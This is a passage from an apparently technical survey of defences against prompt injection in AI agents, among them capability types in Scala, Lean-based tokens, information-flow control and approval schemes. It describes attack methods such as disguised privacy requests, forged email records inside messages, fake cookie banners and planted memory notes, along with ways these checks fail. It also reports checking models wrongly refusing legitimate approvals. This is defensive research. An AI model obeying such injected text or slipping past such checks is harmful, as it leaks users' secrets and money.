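Noninterference, an older and stricter definition, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on Alice's data. It would rule out an assistant that Alice has told to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. That assistant satisfies relative security, even if an email that isn't a meeting request tricks it into sending the calendar, because the attacker learns only what a genuine request would have revealed. The assistant fails if the email also gets it to include a password reset code, because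 the reference agent never sends the code. The plan already determines what the assistant may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate policy.

The definition compares pairs of values, so it can miss how much an injection reveals. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn only whether the guess is right. An injection makes the agent send the whole secret. This still meets the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. It fails a stricter "uniform" version, in which the attacker's messages to the reference agent, such as the guess, may not depend on the secrets.

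The main theorem is that a monitor makes every plan relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, it permanently removes all the tools an injection could call. The proof, verified in the proof-checking program Isabelle, assumes that each injection causes a single call, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees which messages go out but not refusals or exact timing.

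This rule does not limit the summariser, because its plan never uses Fetch. But an assistant that has to answer an email after reading it could no longer send the answer. Relative security does not measure this loss, since the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot answer either. Even a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy relative security. An agent that handles several emails in turn can regain its tools only if it starts with an empty context for each email. Opaque references avoid part of this loss, because there is less reason to withhold the mail tool from a planner that never sees the hostile text.

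Where the agent must both read and send, user approval is an alternative, and Dongol shows that the wording of the approval matters. If Alice approves the next message, whatever it contains, an injection can use up that approval first to send her private data. Approving only the exact message she has seen prevents anything else from going out. An attacker who can measure timing can still learn a little, because the injected message goes out one step early if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply.

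The theory covers only leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent pay the wrong supplier without revealing anything. It also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### Does the request settle which actions are proper?

PACE derives its capabilities from the user's request, and Dongol's planner derives its plan from it. AgentCap treats the request as a trusted source for arguments. All three work well for a request like "forward this invoice to the approver", which names the operation, the object and the recipient. Other ordinary requests leave out some of these details.

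If the employee says "pay this invoice", the account number is in the invoice, not in the request. If the policy protects the recipient and treats the invoice as untrusted, AgentCap refuses the payment even when the invoice is genuine. If the policy relaxes either rule, AgentCap also accepts an attacker's account number. Analyzing the request cannot determine the right account, because the employee has left that choice to a document that an outsider wrote. A separate record of suppliers' accounts, such as ScopeGate's lists, can supply the right number.

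Some needs also become apparent only during the work, which is why Santos-Grueiro's agents completed so little with only their initial access. Progent, an earlier system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested for comparison, has a model write a policy for each task, but these policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 60% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, while AgentCap completed 75%. Portico does better than a fixed scope because somebody has written down in advance what the agent may ask for, which again isn't in the request.

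A user's request can also include a condition that a model can check only by reading untrusted text. For example, Alice allows her assistant to send her calendar to people who request a meeting. A model has to judge whether each email is such a request, and the email's author can influence that judgement. Relative security permits the resulting mistakes because the author could have obtained the same information by asking for a meeting. Alice might still object that the assistant did something she had not authorised.

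Finally, the person making the request may have no right to what they ask for, as when an employee asks an administrator's assistant for everyone's salaries. Authentication only confirms who made the request. The request can narrow what the assistant may do for that employee, but the employer has to set the outer limit, using the employee's own row in the access matrix.

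## Can a programming language enforce these limits on code that an agent writes?

ScopeGate, AgentCap and PACE check tool calls one at a time. Many agents instead write a short program that calls several tools, loops over the results and computes with them. A programming language can restrict which references such a program holds and where it sends them. Agents usually write Python or shell scripts, which don't enforce either limit.

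### A way around the library

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The programmer gives the agent a library with functions to search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. If the agent writes Python, it can bypass the library by calling the standard function for writing files, giving the file's name as text, and adding an entry that it has made up. Any Python code can import a module or open a file by name, so the agent's program has ambient authority over everything its process can reach.

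A sandbox can restrict the process to certain folders and internet hosts, but it can't distinguish genuine entries from invented ones in a file that the agent is allowed to write to. It also can't stop a leak in which every step is permitted, such as reading a private file and then sending its text to a model in the cloud. The door-camera app's ordinary permissions can't stop such a leak either.

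The programmer could replace the Python interpreter with a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it straight to the file. That prevents invented entries, but the agent can no longer sort or filter the entries with code, so the model has to look through them one by one to find the earliest paper.

ELBA, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, has the agent write in Haskell and checks the types in each program before running it. A type describes the kind of value something is, such as a number or text. Entries from DBLP have the type `Trusted Bib`. Only the library can create values of this type, which makes the type a trademark in Morris's sense. The function that appends to the file accepts only these values. Haskell's types also show what effects a piece of code can have. ELBA accepts only programs of a type called `BibIO`, which allows the library's three operations and any computation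 without side effects. A program containing code that writes directly to a file has the wrong type, so ELBA doesn't run it.

### Types that list capabilities

In ELBA, the programmer designs a type for each policy. In TACIT, a system from the Swiss university EPFL, agents write Scala 3, whose compiler tracks individual capabilities. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present TACIT in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, also released as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Existing agents can use TACIT without modification because they connect to it through MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools.

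In Scala, a capability is an ordinary object, such as an open file. An experimental feature called capture checking adds to each type a list of the capabilities that a value can reach, its capture set. The types of functions that take a text and return nothing might be:

| Type | What the function can reach |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | Only the capability `f` |
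| `String => Unit` | Any capabilities |

A function of the first kind is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or have any other outside effect. The compiler works out the capture set from the code, so a function that calls `f.write` captures `f`. Wrapping the file in another object doesn't hide it, because a logger that writes to `f` has `f` in its own capture set. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller capture set where a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse.

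Capture sets also stop a program from keeping a capability for too long. Here the agent asks for access to a folder, which should last only until the closing bracket:

```
val reader = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("prices.txt").read()
}
reader()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file only after access has ended. That function's capture set contains `fs`, which exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result cannot refer to `fs`. The compiler therefore rejects the program before it runs. If the block returned the text of the file instead, the compiler would accept the program, because text captures nothing. A caretaker would let the program run and keep the function, but would refuse the call to `reader()`.

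### Computing with data that stays hidden

TACIT uses pure functions to let an agent work on data that it may not see. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it receives a `Classified` object, which serves as an opaque reference. The program cannot take the text out, but it can pass a function to the object's `map` method. `map` runs the function on the text and wraps the result in a new `Classified` object. This program measures the length of an invoice:

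```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    val invoice = fs.access("secret/invoice.txt").readClassified()
    val length  = invoice.map(text => text.length)
    println(length)
}
```

The compiler accepts it. The function inside `map` only counts characters, so its capture set is empty. `println` has an effect, but it is outside `map` and receives only the wrapped result. When the code prints that result, TACIT shows the user the actual number on a secure channel and shows the agent `Classified(****)`, so the number never enters the cloud model's context.

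This version tries to copy the invoice into an ordinary file:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    val copy    = fs.access("public/copy.txt")
    val invoice = fs.access("secret/invoice.txt").readClassified()
    invoice.map(text => copy.write(text))
}
```

The function passed to `map` now uses `copy`, so its type is `String ->{copy} Unit`. `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, so the compiler reports an error. Replacing `copy.write(text)` with `println(text)` also fails, because printing requires a capability too. FlowFence achieved something similar by running each function in a separate process and labelling its result, while TACIT only has to check the function's type.

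Some work on a document, such as summarising it, requires a language model. TACIT can pass a `Classified` text to a second, trusted model, such as one on the user's own computer, and wrap the answer. The agent can then save a summary of an invoice in a protected file without reading the invoice or the summary. But the agent can't make an action depend on the protected data, for example by paying an invoice only if the total is under 1,000 euros. A pure function can make the comparison, but the result is wrapped, so the agent can't read it, and the function can't make the payment itself.

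### What the guarantee rests on

Full Scala has features that would make these types unreliable. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as a different type, and reflection lets code find and call functions by name while the program runs. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids both and allows only library code that someone has classed as safe.

Some safe libraries use forbidden features internally, for example to cache earlier results. Their programmers can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe without checking.

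Safe mode does not forbid exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because ordinary events such as division by zero cause them. A function passed to `map` could put a secret in an error message, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and can keep them wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and the second model. They do not trust the model that writes the programs, because it may be cooperating fully with an attacker. Earlier papers by some of the same researchers contain machine-checked proofs for the basic type system behind capture checking, but there is not yet a proof that safe mode as a whole provides its guarantees.

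The types also don't determine how much access an agent should have. In the examples above, the agent's code requests a folder by name, so whoever sets up the library must decide which requests to grant and which folders to protect. If the code reads a secret from an unprotected folder, it gets the secret as ordinary text.

### Attacks on a project with secrets

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with API keys, a database and confidential documents in a secret folder. They combined each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injections. Some injections were requests for the secrets, written as notes in the code, and others imitated error messages that required a password or supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the folder. In another 11 cases, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. They counted an attack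 as successful if secret content appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Leaks in 120 injection cases: unprotected → protected | Leaks in 11 malicious requests: unprotected → protected | Legitimate tasks completed: unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 83.3% → 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 88.3% → 90.0% |

Neither model leaked anything with the `Classified` type. Without it, whether a model leaked data depended on how well it resisted attacks. Claude also completed more tasks with the type. The researchers suggest that without it, Claude often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

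They also ran the AgentDojo benchmark with two other models and compared TACIT's results with those that CaMeL's developers had reported. Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded against TACIT. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel, which AgentDojo counts as a success for the attacker. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

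| Suite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

With o4-mini, TACIT's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than the other system's on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks, although the paper describes the two systems' scores as comparable.

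The rule about pure functions also seems to have been weaker in this test. The function for sending money requires no capability in its published signature, and the researchers told the models that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. A program could apparently read the account number in a hidden bill and send money to that account inside `map`. This makes paying bills possible, but the payment would also go through if an attacker had changed the account number. AgentDojo's attacks do not test this case.

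### The cost of writing in Scala

A separate experiment compared agents that wrote Scala for TACIT with agents that made ordinary tool calls. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates conversations with customers of an airline and a shop. The other is the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary tool calls | Scala programs |
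|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Airline, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| Airline, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Shop, gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Shop, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| Shop, DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

Writing Scala barely reduced the agents' performance, and it slightly improved their performance on τ²-bench. The researchers think the types and the compiler's error messages gave the models clearer information. In the τ²-bench runs, between 0.3% and 8% of the programs needed another attempt. But the agents received the customers' records as ordinary data, so the experiment measures only the effect of writing typed programs, not the effect of working with hidden data.

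A later system from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did less well. It lets the model's code control more of the agent, including when to call the model again. On 392 tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. That is a gap of 14 points, though the paper calls the results "on par". TACIT's Scala programs never fell more than 2 points behind ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 22% of the programs DeepSeek wrote for the shop. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected up to 89%, depending on the type of task. Both models had their reasoning switched off, which may have made it harder for them to write correct code.

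### Tokens as arguments in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that runs agents. The system is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that the computer checks. A person gives the first agent a grant, which is a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the grant. The file token lists the folders that the agent may use, the network token lists the permitted hosts, and the token for Git, which tracks versions of files, lists the permitted branches and remote repositories.

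In L3M, every method that interacts with the outside world takes a token as an argument. To fetch a web page, a tool must call a method with a network token and an address, and L3M checks the address against the hosts in the token. Only the module that defines a type of token can create one, and a checking program stops the build if code elsewhere attempts it. L3M also leaves a tool off the model's list if the agent lacks the tokens for it. An agent without network access therefore has no web tool to call, even if an injection contains instructions to use one.

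Agents can write new tools for themselves under the same limits. For example, an agent might write a Lean program that searches a folder for unfinished work. The program's type has to list the kinds of access it uses, here only reading files. If the program tries to fetch a web page without listing network access, the type check fails. If it lists network access but the agent has no network token, L3M doesn't offer the tool. The program runs with the tokens the agent already has, so writing it gives the agent no new rights.

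Eisenach and colleagues have machine-checked proofs of several properties, but each covers only part of what an agent does:

| Subject | What Lean has checked | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | The text of an accepted path cannot lead out of the permitted folders | A run-time check has to refuse links that lead elsewhere |
| Tokens | L3M creates a token only if the grant includes that access | Checks during the build prevent forged tokens |
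| Sub-agents | A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | A person can widen a grant later |
| Agents' own tools | A program directly names only approved components | Lean and the code behind those components must work correctly |

The researchers argue that the separate properties fit together, but no theorem covers a whole session. They also haven't proved that a malicious Lean program can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it. They trust Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code and several outside programs, including Git.

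L3M limits what an agent can reach, but not yet what it does with the information it gets. An agent that may read a key and may also upload files can copy the key into a file and upload it. TACIT's compiler would reject a program that tried this if the key were in a protected folder.

The researchers measured L3M's usefulness on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using Claude Opus 5, but did not test any attacks. Each agent had three attempts per task:

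| Agent | Tasks solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with no permission checks | 59.5 |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0 |
| L3M without a shell or tools written by the agent | 24.3 |

The researchers estimate that L3M can do about two thirds as much without a shell as with one. The drop in successful attempts is larger, from 34 to 18. The tools that agents wrote for themselves made a difference of only one task. Part of the gap between L3M and Claude Code may be unrelated to restrictions, because the researchers had not yet tuned L3M's instructions or tools.

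### Checking before or during the run

A compiler checks a whole program before any of it runs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller expects a number. Python would change the balance before it reached the mistake. LACUNA rejects the program, so the balance stays at 100, and the model can use the error message to try again. The check also covers code that would run only for unusual data, which a test could easily miss.

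Compile-time checks also remove the need to label every value while the program runs. CaMeL labels values this way, using its own interpreter for a restricted form of Python in which agents can't define functions. Letting agents define functions and checking programs in advance would require working out which function each variable might stand for, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Scala's types already contain this information, so the compiler can check each function separately. Odersky and colleagues add that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as text. FIDES avoids this by labelling the whole conversation, but then has to block many later calls.

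But some facts are unknown until the program runs. A type can require a file reference instead of text, but it cannot show where a link on the disk leads. ELBA, TACIT and L3M all check file paths again at run time. Access that ends with an outside event, such as tests passing in Portico, also needs a run-time check.

The main drawback of compile-time checks is that they depend on one language. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only language ready for practical use that tracks capabilities in its types, and even there the feature is experimental. Someone who knows Scala 3 well has to write the library that connects programs to the outside world. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and each of the τ²-bench services needed a few hundred more. Run-time systems such as AgentCap can check an agent's calls whatever language the agent uses.

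The guarantee also doesn't cover outside programs. If TACIT lets an agent run one, such as Git, the Scala compiler cannot tell what that program will do. The only protection left is the list of permitted commands, so the researchers recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox as well. TACIT also does not try to prevent leaks through timing, for example from a pure function that takes longer when a hidden invoice is above a certain amount.

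## What can still go wrong when no reference is forged or opened?

References limit which data an agent can open and where it can send that data. Even when they work perfectly, an observer may infer a secret from what the agent does, a document may contain false information, the planner may pick the wrong document, or a secret may not have been marked as secret.

### Leaks through the choice of action

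Suppose an assistant has to arrange a call about an employee's pay. Ann deals with salaries above 50,000 euros and Ben with the rest. The planner has only a reference to the salary:

```
answer = ask(#SALARY, "Is it above 50,000?")
if answer is yes:
    send("Please call me", Ann)
else:
    send("Please call me", Ben)
```

The message doesn't contain the salary, but anyone who sees which colleague received it learns whether the salary is above 50,000, which is one bit of information. If the plan could also send no message, its three outcomes could reveal up to log2(3), or about 1.6, bits. This leak happens through ordinary calls that the mail tool is meant to carry out, whereas a covert channel relies on an unusual signal such as the speed of the machine.

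Two definitions of secrecy treat this leak differently. Both compare two versions of the user's data that agree on everything public and differ only in a secret, such as a salary of 60,000 in one and 40,000 in the other. Noninterference requires the agent to produce the same public results from both. The assistant fails this requirement because Ann gets a message in one version and Ben gets one in the other.

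Explicit secrecy is a weaker requirement. To test it, someone runs the agent on one version, records its tool calls, and carries out the same calls on the other version without letting the agent choose again. If *g* is the combined effect of the recorded calls, and *d1* and *d2* are the two versions, then *g*(*d1*) and *g*(*d2*) must agree on everything public. With a salary of 60,000, the assistant's only call that matters sends "Please call me" to Ann. The same call on the other version sends her the same words, so the assistant passes.

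| What the agent does | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the salary to Ann | Fails | Fails |
| Writes to Ann or Ben, depending on the salary | Fails | Passes |
| Writes to Ann, whatever the salary is | Passes | Passes |

FIDES, the planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, guarantees only explicit secrecy. Its developers judged noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call that might write to a public place after any call that might have read a secret. For example, an assistant that had looked up a salary could no longer post the lunch menu publicly. They note that TaintDroid, a system for tracking data on Android phones, and web browsers have made the same compromise. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of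 network packets.

FIDES's labels stop some leaks of this kind, because a policy can keep outsiders from receiving text that the planner wrote after opening a confidential answer. But a policy may exempt yes/no answers, and stored public text keeps its public label when the planner sends it by reference. A stricter remedy is to choose the calls before anyone consults the secret. For example, the assistant could write to both Ann and Ben every time, though one of the messages would be unnecessary.

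Hostile text can exploit the same gap in the opposite direction, by steering the agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports new runs of CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program with a loop that had an instruction for each tool. In two trials, an injection in the file took effect through this loop. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

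### Agents that interpret privacy rules themselves

Many assistants have no such checks and rely on privacy instructions in the model's prompt. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these instructions protect a secret when an outsider asks for it indirectly. In the paper's running example, Jane's assistant has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife Emily tries to obtain. She uses no prompt injection and sends only ordinary requests.

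One set of instructions told the assistant to check who was asking, ask Mark for consent and wait for a reply from his own account. An earlier project called SPR had found this wording by automated search, and it stopped nearly all attempts to forge Mark's consent. However, the procedure starts only if the assistant recognises a message as a request for information. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that avoid looking like one:

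- The outsider presents the disclosure as the assistant's share of some joint work on a common page.
- The outsider asks the assistant to clean up a list of true and false entries. The assistant deletes the false ones, and the entries that remain reveal the truth.
- The outsider splits the request between an email and a shared page, so that the assistant doesn't connect the two.

In the clean-up attack, the assistant never writes a word about Mark. It leaks the diagnosis entirely through its choice of action.

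In FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, the assistant can still misunderstand a request, but code decides when to run a check. Before the assistant starts, the data's owner or a program registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. Another program tracks which records may have influenced the assistant. An interceptor pauses every call that writes or shares something and looks up the recipient. It allows the call if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of untrusted ones. For any other recipient, a separate language model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

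A language model therefore still makes the final judgement. But the outsider can't prevent the check, and the checking model isn't given the conversation in which the outsider made the request seem harmless. By the paper's theorem, protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this model wrongly outputs "safe", but the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of harmless tasks the assistant completed.

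| | Simple consent instructions | Two-stage consent procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged consent | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Joint work | 31.8 | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Clean-up | 54.7 | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split request | 13.3 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9 | 44.7 | 72.4 |

The more elaborate instructions did better against the attack that came up during their search, but worse against all three new ones. Results hardly changed with two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the joint-work attack caused 61.9% of the items to leak under the two-stage procedure and 0.6% under FlowSeal.

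With FlowSeal's interceptor switched off, the joint-work attack leaked 28.4% of the items. With a checking model that always answered "safe", it leaked 24.9%. With one that always answered "blocked", the assistant completed no harmless tasks. The researchers describe the privacy instructions in FlowSeal's prompt as not critical to security, but removing them raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 8.8%. Without these instructions, the assistant presumably attempts more risky messages, which gives the checking model more chances to make a mistake.

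Under FlowSeal, the assistant also often fails to share items when it should. In a version of the test where the owner was willing to consent, it delivered only 32.7% of the requested items and asked for consent less often than under four other defences, which delivered 61.0% to 85.6%.

A smaller test used real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. Under the clean-up attack, 34.7% of the items leaked from an assistant with PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a language model gives advice that the assistant can ignore. None leaked with FlowSeal. This test counted a disclosure as a leak only if it repeated a sensitive fact word for word.

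FIDES checks its policies in ordinary code, but Shim and colleagues, who didn't test it, write that its model enforces them and that it would therefore be vulnerable to their attacks. Opaque references would also have changed the clean-up attack, because a planner that held Mark's records only by reference couldn't tell a true entry from a false one. The leak would return, at one bit per entry, if the planner asked a quarantined model about each entry and deleted entries according to the answers.

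### False contents, delivered intact

A reference ensures that the approver receives the supplier's invoice exactly as it arrived, but not that the invoice is accurate. If a criminal has broken into the supplier's mail account and changed the bank details, the approver receives the false details. A quarantined model can also write a false summary, which the resolver will deliver as it would a true one.

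*The LLMbda Calculus* finds that the same kinds of attack still succeed against four separate systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT. In one, the user tells the agent to pay whatever a document says. In another, the agent quotes a hotel review that contains the attacker's recommendation. The paper calls these the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. A label can record that an account number came from an email, but not whether the account is the supplier's.

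Attackers can also falsify where information appears to come from. Choi and colleagues, whose false "Read More" button made browser agents buy a product, describe a similar attack by email. The body of the attacker's message contains text laid out like a second email record, with alice@gmail.com as the sender. A language model may treat this text as a separate email from Alice, whereas a conventional program would parse it as part of the attacker's message.

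This resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form contains the punctuation that separates parts of a database command. Some agents' tools put a backslash before such punctuation to mark it as ordinary text. A conventional program then reads it as text, but a language model may still read it as a separator. In tests with six models, such false records succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% with the structure of web pages. Against existing agent defences, injected instructions worked in at most 0.7% of cases, while injected data worked in up to 50%.

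The false record can't mislead a planner that sees only references, but it can mislead the planner's quarantined model. If the planner requests the account number Alice sent, the quarantined model may return the attacker's. To prevent this, a program can select Alice's messages using the sender recorded by the mail server and give the quarantined model only those. The account number can still be false if someone has taken over Alice's email account, so payments also need a separate list of verified accounts, such as ScopeGate's.

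No such list exists for much of what appears on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer, with a vision model reading the screen for the planner. An attacker can show the vision model a fabricated cookie banner. The researchers tried to catch such fakes by having one model check the page's code and another check a screenshot. The two models struggled to tell fabricated banners from genuine ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. With the extra checks, the agent also processed about 6.6 times as much text as an undefended agent.

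### The wrong object behind a plausible name

If an employee asks the agent to forward the supplier's latest invoice to the approver, the planner may see two attachments, #DATA2 from Monday and #DATA5 from Tuesday. The later one could be a revised invoice or the supplier's terms and conditions, so a planner that chooses by date may send the wrong file. This can happen without an attacker, and the FIDES paper notes that models misread users' intentions even when all the data are trustworthy. An attacker who can send mail that matches the search can also cause the mistake by sending the latest attachment. One of the four attacks that beat SecureClaw on AgentDojo ended with an action on the wrong object.

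Hiding more from the planner makes these mistakes harder to notice. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for protecting an agent's persistent memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. When the planner searches untrusted notes, it gets an opaque reference (a "handle") whether the search found the right note, a wrong one or nothing. The handle therefore reveals nothing about the memory's contents, but the planner also can't detect a failed search.

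PerMIT relies on whoever approves the action to notice that a handle refers to the wrong text. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The search may return the number or an instruction that a web page planted in an earlier session, and the planner's call looks the same either way. Before the email is sent, a confirmation screen shows the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's original request, so the user can reject the planted instruction.

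A resolver can catch some errors without asking anyone. For the invoice, it could check that the attachment came from the supplier's address and is the right type of file. Short summaries like SecureClaw's also help the planner choose between references.

### What an approval leaves open

PerMIT trusts only what the user has typed or approved on the confirmation screen. Everything that comes from a tool is untrusted, including error messages and summaries by the quarantined model. Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem, which they call action integrity, about tools that the operator has classed as sensitive, such as sending email. It states that every argument reaching such a tool exactly matches either a value the user typed or one the user approved for that tool.

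The theorem holds for any planner, any attack and any behaviour of the quarantined model, but only under four assumptions. The system must label data correctly by source, stored notes must never change, the confirmation screen must show the true contents, and whoever approves a value must intend it to go to that tool. A language model can approve values in place of the user, but it can violate the last assumption, and the theorem does not cover how often this happens.

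Their second theorem is a conditional form of noninterference. It covers two runs with the same typed input from the user and all the same random choices, but different untrusted notes. If the confirmation screens and the user's decisions on them are also the same, the planner behaves identically in both runs. Untrusted notes can therefore influence the planner only through what the screens show and what the user decides.

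Jiang and colleagues verified both theorems in Lean, the language of L3M, for a single user and for sessions of any length. The proofs don't cover the system's features for sharing notes between users, or complete runs in which the agent processes items in batches. They also can't establish that the installed software matches the mathematical model.

An approval in PerMIT remains valid after the call it was given for. It ties a value to a tool, but not to a purpose, a time, an argument position or the values of the other arguments. Suppose an employee approves the text of a salary table for an email to the personnel department. A month later, she approves an outside accountant's address for an email about an invoice. Both values are now approved for the mail tool, so the planner can email the salary table to the accountant without further approval, and every argument in that call satisfies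 the theorem.

An approved value can also leak through other tools. The planner can read the value once it is approved, and in PerMIT's basic version the planner can put any text in calls to tools that the operator hasn't classed as sensitive. If web search is one of these tools, the salaries could end up in a search query. An optional setting extends the exact-value check to these tools, though Lean has checked only part of it.

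SecureClaw avoids both problems because each approval covers one complete request and can be used only once. PerMIT's reusable approvals spare users repeated questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a person or another agent could review related notes together before approving the combination, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers have extended reuse to groups, where an entry becomes available to everyone without further confirmation once ten users have endorsed it. Mistaken endorsements can therefore expose people who never saw the entry. The researchers calculate that each attempt to get a hostile entry accepted has at most a 0.9% chance of success, assuming that honest reviewers catch at least 60% of such entries and that the attacker controls no more than two identities. In a live trial, none of 12 planted entries became available to everyone.

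To test the protection for a single user, the researchers used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction through an email in one session and tries to trigger it in a later one. When PerMIT's planner had to get approval from a language model or from a simulated user who was always right, no attack succeeded with any of seven models. However, four of the main models, when checking their own requests, wrongly refused 9% to 14% of requests to approve legitimate values. With two small checking models, the range was 8% to 32%.

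### Unmarked data and overlooked tools

FlowSeal can protect only registered records. In one test conversation, the assistant disclosed a health detail missing from the register, and the interceptor let it through. As with SecureClaw's unmarked fields, it is safer to register a record when in doubt.

A tool can also bypass a correctly designed check. Trojan Hippo includes a strict defence that blocks outgoing email once the agent has read anything untrusted. Jiang and colleagues found that with the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks got past it in each of two memory configurations. They traced the fault to the code of the email search tool, which notified one component that the session was untrusted but not the separate component that the mail tool checked before sending.

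In all four successful attacks, the log shows an untrusted search followed by a check that still treated the session as trusted. The logs don't prove that the planted notes caused the emails. Sending every tool call through a single program that keeps one record of what the agent has read makes such omissions less likely. FlowSeal's live version works this way for Gmail and Notion. The operator still has to make sure the agent has no other route to the outside, such as a shell.

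### Who has tested these systems?

Most published figures come from the people who designed the defence, and most of the test attacks are fixed texts written before the defence existed. Clever wording in an email cannot change the result when a program compares a recipient with an approved list, but it may sway a quarantined model, a checking model or a tired user. Tests with fixed attacks therefore tell us little about the parts of a system that still judge text.

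The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. GPT-4o and the other models in many of these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones often resist standard injections without help. On Trojan Hippo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even with no defence, so PerMIT's perfect score with that model shows no benefit. Kimi K2.5 is more informative, because up to 80% of the attacks succeeded against it without a defence. But even when PerMIT approved every request automatically, at most 10% of attacks succeeded on any of the four main models. Most attacks had failed before a decision was needed, so the results are weak evidence of how well the checking models would recognise a hostile value. Each configuration also had only 20 test cases, and zero successful attacks in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15%.

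A few outside tests appeared in 2026. One of them, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, examined Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy outside the agent's context. An adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence, succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. By contrast, in earlier work that the paper cites, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences inside the model's context from nearly zero to over 90%. The test covered one defence and one openly available model, with three repetitions. The paper leaves CaMeL and stronger attacks to later work.

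Other outside tests, such as the CaMeL reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus*, have examined usefulness as well as security. Jiang and colleagues report that when AgentDyn's developers tested CaMeL, it completed none of the benchmark's tasks. The closest thing to an independent attack on FIDES is a test in *A2M* of a reconstructed version, against which some attacks still succeeded.

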